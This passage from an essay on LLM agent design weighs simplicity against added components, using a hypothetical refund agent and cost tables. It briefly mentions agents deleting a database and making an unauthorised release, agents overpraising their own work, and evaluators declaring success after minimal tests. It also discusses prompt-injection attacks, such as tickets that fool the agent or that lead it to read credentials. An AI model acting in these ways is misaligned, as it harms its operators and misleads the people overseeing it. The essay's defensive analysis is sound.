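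Requiring a measured gain is also stricter than it looks. Telling a 70% success rate from a 60% one takes about 350 runs of each design, and a small team that cannot do that many runs cannot justify an addition, even a useful one.

### Where the advice comes from

The advice is much older than language models. Saltzer (1973), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, described the security of an early shared computer system at MIT. One of its design principles was to keep the design small and simple, a rule "stated so often that it becomes tiresome to hear." Saltzer repeated it because security flaws are hard to notice. Ordinary users don't try improper ways of getting access, so a system can run well for years with a flaw that would allow it. Finding the flaw means checking the protection code line by line, which is practical only if the code is short.

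Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* called this principle "economy of mechanism". The reasoning applies to the refund agent because honest customers don't plant false notices, so months of correct refunds are no evidence that the agent would resist one. It applies less well to the language model inside the agent, which nobody can check line by line. A developer can check only the code around the model, which is a reason to put security decisions in that code.

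Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about protection mechanisms, and two of their other principles complicate any general argument for using fewer parts. Separation of privilege adds a part by requiring two keys to open one lock. Least privilege gives each program only the permissions it needs, which may mean splitting one program into several.

Smith (2012) reviewed the 1975 principles and found that least privilege was thriving, but that software makers had left economy of mechanism "far behind" because they attract buyers with new features, and each feature adds complexity. If the market for agents works the same way, advice to hold back on features will be hard to follow, while limits on permissions are more likely to last.

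Companies that build agents revived the advice for practical reasons. Anthropic argued in December 2024 that agents cost more, take longer and can compound their errors, and that frameworks can hide the prompts and responses a developer needs to see. It recommended adding complexity only when this demonstrably improves results. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, from 2025, recommends getting as much as possible out of a single agent first. It suggests splitting the agent when a prompt has too many if-then branches or the model keeps choosing the wrong tool. Overlap between tools matters more than their number, since some agents manage more than 15 distinct tools while others struggle with fewer than 10 similar ones.

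Yan (2025), of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave the best-known argument against teams of agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In Yan's example, a main agent splits the task of copying the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that doesn't match it. Sending both subagents the full history makes them less likely to misunderstand the task, but they can still choose different visual styles because neither can see the other's work. Yan concluded that actions carry implicit decisions, that conflicting decisions give bad results, and that a single agent working in sequence should be the default.

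Ten months later, Yan revised this view. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that Cognition now runs multi-agent systems that work, as long as only one agent makes changes. The others contribute advice, reviews or search results. Yan still regards large groups of agents that negotiate freely as mostly a distraction.

Anthropic still advises keeping agents simple, but it has become more specific about the exceptions. *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes teams that spent months on elaborate designs, then found that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. It recommends using more than one agent in three situations: when irrelevant material is filling up the context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, and when an agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions. It estimates that several agents use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one. Anthropic sells tokens,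 so advising people to use fewer agents runs against its commercial interest. A few months later, *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) observed that some teams choose a design because it sounds sophisticated.

### Three meanings of "simple"

Yan's revision allows more agents but still lets only one of them change anything, so it adds components while still restricting permissions. An agent can be simple because it has few components, leaves few decisions to the model, or has few permissions. These kinds of simplicity can conflict, as four possible changes to the refund agent show.

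| Change | Components | Decisions left to the model | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the accounts agent into the refund agent | Fewer | About the same | More for the model that reads customers' tickets |
| Replace all the tools with one command line | Fewer | More | Many more |
| Write a fixed procedure for each kind of ticket | More | Fewer | The same |
| Let the agent propose refunds, and have a separate program check and pay them | More | About the same | Fewer |

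The command line is the clearest case because minimal coding agents have very few components, yet the model can run any command the computer accepts. This access is reasonable in an isolated test environment but reckless for an agent that reads strangers' messages and has access to payments.

The argument is strongest when "simple" means few permissions. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion of Replit's database and the unauthorised Cline release, and a developer can check them by reading code. Leaving fewer decisions to the model also has decent support, since most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed set the sequence of tasks in advance. The evidence for using fewer components is mixed, because extra components helped some models and hurt others, and the effect changed with the task.

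### Secure designs add components on purpose

CaMeL adds a second model, an interpreter and a set of policies to make an agent safer. Engineers at Anthropic came to a similar view from experience. Their *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that at first kept the harness, the session record and the sandbox where Claude ran code in one container.

The single container was hard to debug. A bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a crashed container all looked the same from outside. To find out which had happened, an engineer had to open the container, but it often held customers' data, so in practice the team could not investigate. The container was also insecure, because the code Claude wrote ran in the same place as the credentials for other systems. An attacker using prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment.

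The engineers split the container into three parts. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, and a crash in the sandbox comes back as an ordinary error. The session record is stored separately, so a new harness can continue after the old one fails. The sandbox cannot access credentials. When Claude needs an outside service, a separate program fetches the credential and makes the call.

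This is good evidence against equating safety with few components, although the company gives no figures for debugging time or successful attacks. It doesn't support adding more model calls, since the new boundaries are ordinary code with narrow interfaces. Saltzer would probably have recognised them as protection mechanisms small enough to check. The reply therefore refutes the argument only if "simple" means having few components. In the other two senses, the new design is no more complex than the old one, and the sandbox has fewer permissions.

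### A separate evaluator can catch errors

Anthropic's engineer and Yan both defend using a second agent to check the first one's work. The engineer found that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see it is mediocre. Yan reports that Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that Devin writes. About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors or security flaws.

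Yan's reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the coding agent beforehand, which seems to contradict the earlier advice to share everything. According to Yan, the reviewer can question the coding agent's assumptions because it starts with a short context and has to work out what the code does by reading it. The coding agent then uses its knowledge of what the user wants to decide which objections to act on.

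The refund agent's reviewer also had a short context, but it didn't include the policy. Cognition's reviewer sees the code changes and can read the rest of the code. A comparable reviewer for the shop would receive the ticket, the order and the policy, and decide what the customer is owed before seeing the agent's answer.

The bug count is limited evidence. Cognition sells both agents, and Yan doesn't say how many objections were false alarms or how many of the bugs Devin would have found on a second look. Anthropic also warns of evaluators that run one or two tests and declare success. Still, a team can accept this reply without rejecting the argument for simplicity, because an evaluator that measurably catches errors meets the condition in that argument's conclusion.

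### A single long context can be hard to inspect

A single agent keeps its whole history in one place, but a developer may have to read hundreds of pages of it. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent whose order lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to a conversation about a technical fault. A separate lookup agent could read the purchase history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. That would leave less irrelevant text in the main agent's context and less for the developer to read.

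But summaries can also hide the cause of a failure. Suppose the kitchen shop gave the policy search to a subagent, and it returned "card refunds within 60 days". The main agent would make the same wrong payment as in the kettle run, but the text that contradicts it would be in the subagent's context. A developer who read only the main trace would see a decision that was reasonable given that summary.

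A complete record probably matters more for debugging than the number of agents. Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps the session record outside the model's context window, so the harness can go back to any part of it even after a summary has replaced the original text in the window. That would help with either one long run or several short ones. Researchers could compare the two designs directly by giving developers failed runs of the same tasks from each and measuring how long they take to find the fault.

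### Better models change which parts are worth having

As models improve, some components become what Anthropic calls "dead weight", as its context resets did. Anthropic's engineer still argues against skipping the extra components and waiting for better models, because the range of useful designs "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves". With each new model, some tasks stop needing an evaluator, but the model can also take on harder tasks where an evaluator helps again.

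Cognition's experience fits this view. The company let a small, fast model consult a stronger one when it got stuck. At first this worked poorly, because the small model was bad at judging when it needed help and what to ask. A later version of the small model did better, though still not well enough for Yan. The same arrangement already works between two leading models, with each handling the problems it is better at.

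This is a strong objection to treating simplicity as a phase that ends permanently. It also makes measurement more important, because a gain measured on last year's model may have disappeared with the current one. Teams that test a component when they add it should test again whenever the model changes, by removing the component and comparing results.

### Waiting gives up useful work

*You Should Build Multi-Agents*, from Cognition's rival Cosine, gives the most direct version of this reply. It compares dismissing multi-agent systems to dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. The comparison is weak, because a processor's cores follow exact instructions while agents can misunderstand one another.

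Research tasks provide better evidence. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent with several subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. Willison (2025) had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the trouble, but declared himself "sold" in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the system.

The 90.2% may partly reflect a larger token budget, since Anthropic itself estimates that several agents use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one. The task also suited the design, because the subagents searched for information without changing anything. Yan notes that both companies found read-only agents to be the design's first good use.

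A gain that large would meet the argument's condition, since the argument allows added complexity when measurements show that it helps. The reply is a stronger objection to the agencies' stricter advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That advice accounts for the harm an agent might do but not for the harm of leaving work undone, such as honest customers waiting for refunds while the shop's staff clear a backlog.

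### When would the gaps be closed?

The argument is for restraint "until these gaps close", but its supporters rarely say how anyone would know that they had. The agencies' version, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, is "Until security practices, evaluation methods, and standards mature". Without a test, developers can't settle whether this has happened or ever will. A team could check the conditions proposed here.

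| Gap | Proposed condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causes | On natural failures, a judge clearly beats the best positional rule, and correcting the step it names repairs most runs that a placebo does not | Partly met: leading models beat positional rules on Who&When but still miss most faulty steps in long traces |
| Replay | In a random sample of production runs, restored copies match the originals, including hidden state | Shown only in simulated environments |
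| Injection | Outside testers who know the defence, and have many attempts, rarely cause harm, while the agent completes nearly as much work as before | Not met for open-ended tasks |
| Shared practice | Tracing conventions reach a stable release, and common frameworks follow them | Not met: the AI conventions had no official release by August |

The first condition depends on agreeing in advance what the right answer is. Naagarajan and Streif tested GPT-4o on 39 failed airline runs in which the label usually marked the point where the agent gave up. In the 32 runs with at least six steps, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps 18 times and matched the label only 6 times. In the seven shorter runs, where early and late steps are nearly the same, it matched the label every time. Like the Mistral judge in the same study, it seems to have been looking for an early cause that the labels did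 not mark.

Models may never become immune to prompt injection, and the NCSC's David C doubts that they will. The table's condition for the injection gap therefore concerns harm, which permissions and code can limit even when an attack fools the model.

The gaps also don't have to close for everyone at once. An agent that reads only the company's own documents can go ahead without meeting the injection condition, as long as outsiders can't edit those documents. A coding agent that starts each run in a fresh container is already close to meeting the replay condition. The kitchen shop's agent reads strangers' text and makes payments, so it has to meet more of the conditions than most.

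### Should the refund agent have a review?

The shop can use the argument to decide whether to add a pre-payment review that includes the policy document in its input. The following figures are invented.

- The agent handles 1,000 tickets a month and pays 600 refunds, 40 of them wrongly. Each wrong refund costs the shop $60 on average.
- The review costs $0.03 per refund in model calls and $300 a month in developers' time. It catches 60% of wrong refunds and objects to 3% of correct ones.
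- A member of staff can settle a doubtful case correctly for $4. Refusing a refund to a customer who is owed one costs $100 in lost business.
- Of the 600 refunds, 80 come more than 30 days after delivery, and these include 30 of the 40 wrong ones.

Given the last figure, the shop could use a rule in the refund tool instead of the review, sending every card refund after day 30 to staff. The rule needs no model, because the delivery date is in the shop's own records, and it needs almost no upkeep.

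| Design | Wrong refunds stopped | Correct refunds refused | Cases sent to staff | Net gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review that can refuse a refund | 24 | 17 | 0 | −$578 |
| Review that can only send a refund to staff | 24 | 0 | 41 | $958 |
| Day-30 rule | 30 | 0 | 80 | $1,480 |
| Day-30 rule, and a review that can send other refunds to staff | 36 | 0 | 101 | $1,440 |

Whether the same review makes or loses money depends on what happens after an objection. Automatically refusing all 41 refunds that draw an objection stops 24 wrong ones, which saves $1,440, but also blocks 17 correct ones, which costs $1,700. Sending all 41 cases to staff instead costs only $164.

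The day-30 rule does better than either kind of review. It leaves only 10 wrong refunds, such as payments for goods the customer never sent back. Catching six of them with the review saves $360, but the review costs $400 in staff time, model calls and upkeep. On these figures, the shop should adopt the rule and leave out the review.

The $40 difference is too small to be sure of. If the shop tested the reviewer on 40 refunds it knew to be wrong and the reviewer caught 24, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be about 45% to 74%. Over that range, the effect of adding the review to the rule would run from a loss of about $125 a month to a gain of about $40. Staff might also make mistakes. If they approved a third of the wrong refunds they saw, the three designs that rely on them would all earn less, but their order would stay the same.

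Attacks are another reason to start with the rule. A ticket that fools the agent may also fool a reviewer that reads it, but its wording cannot change the delivery date in the shop's records. The rule does not stop attacks in the first 30 days, though a review might stop some of them.

A shop with more expensive goods could decide the opposite. If everything else stays the same, adding the review to the rule saves more than it costs once the average wrong refund costs more than about $67.
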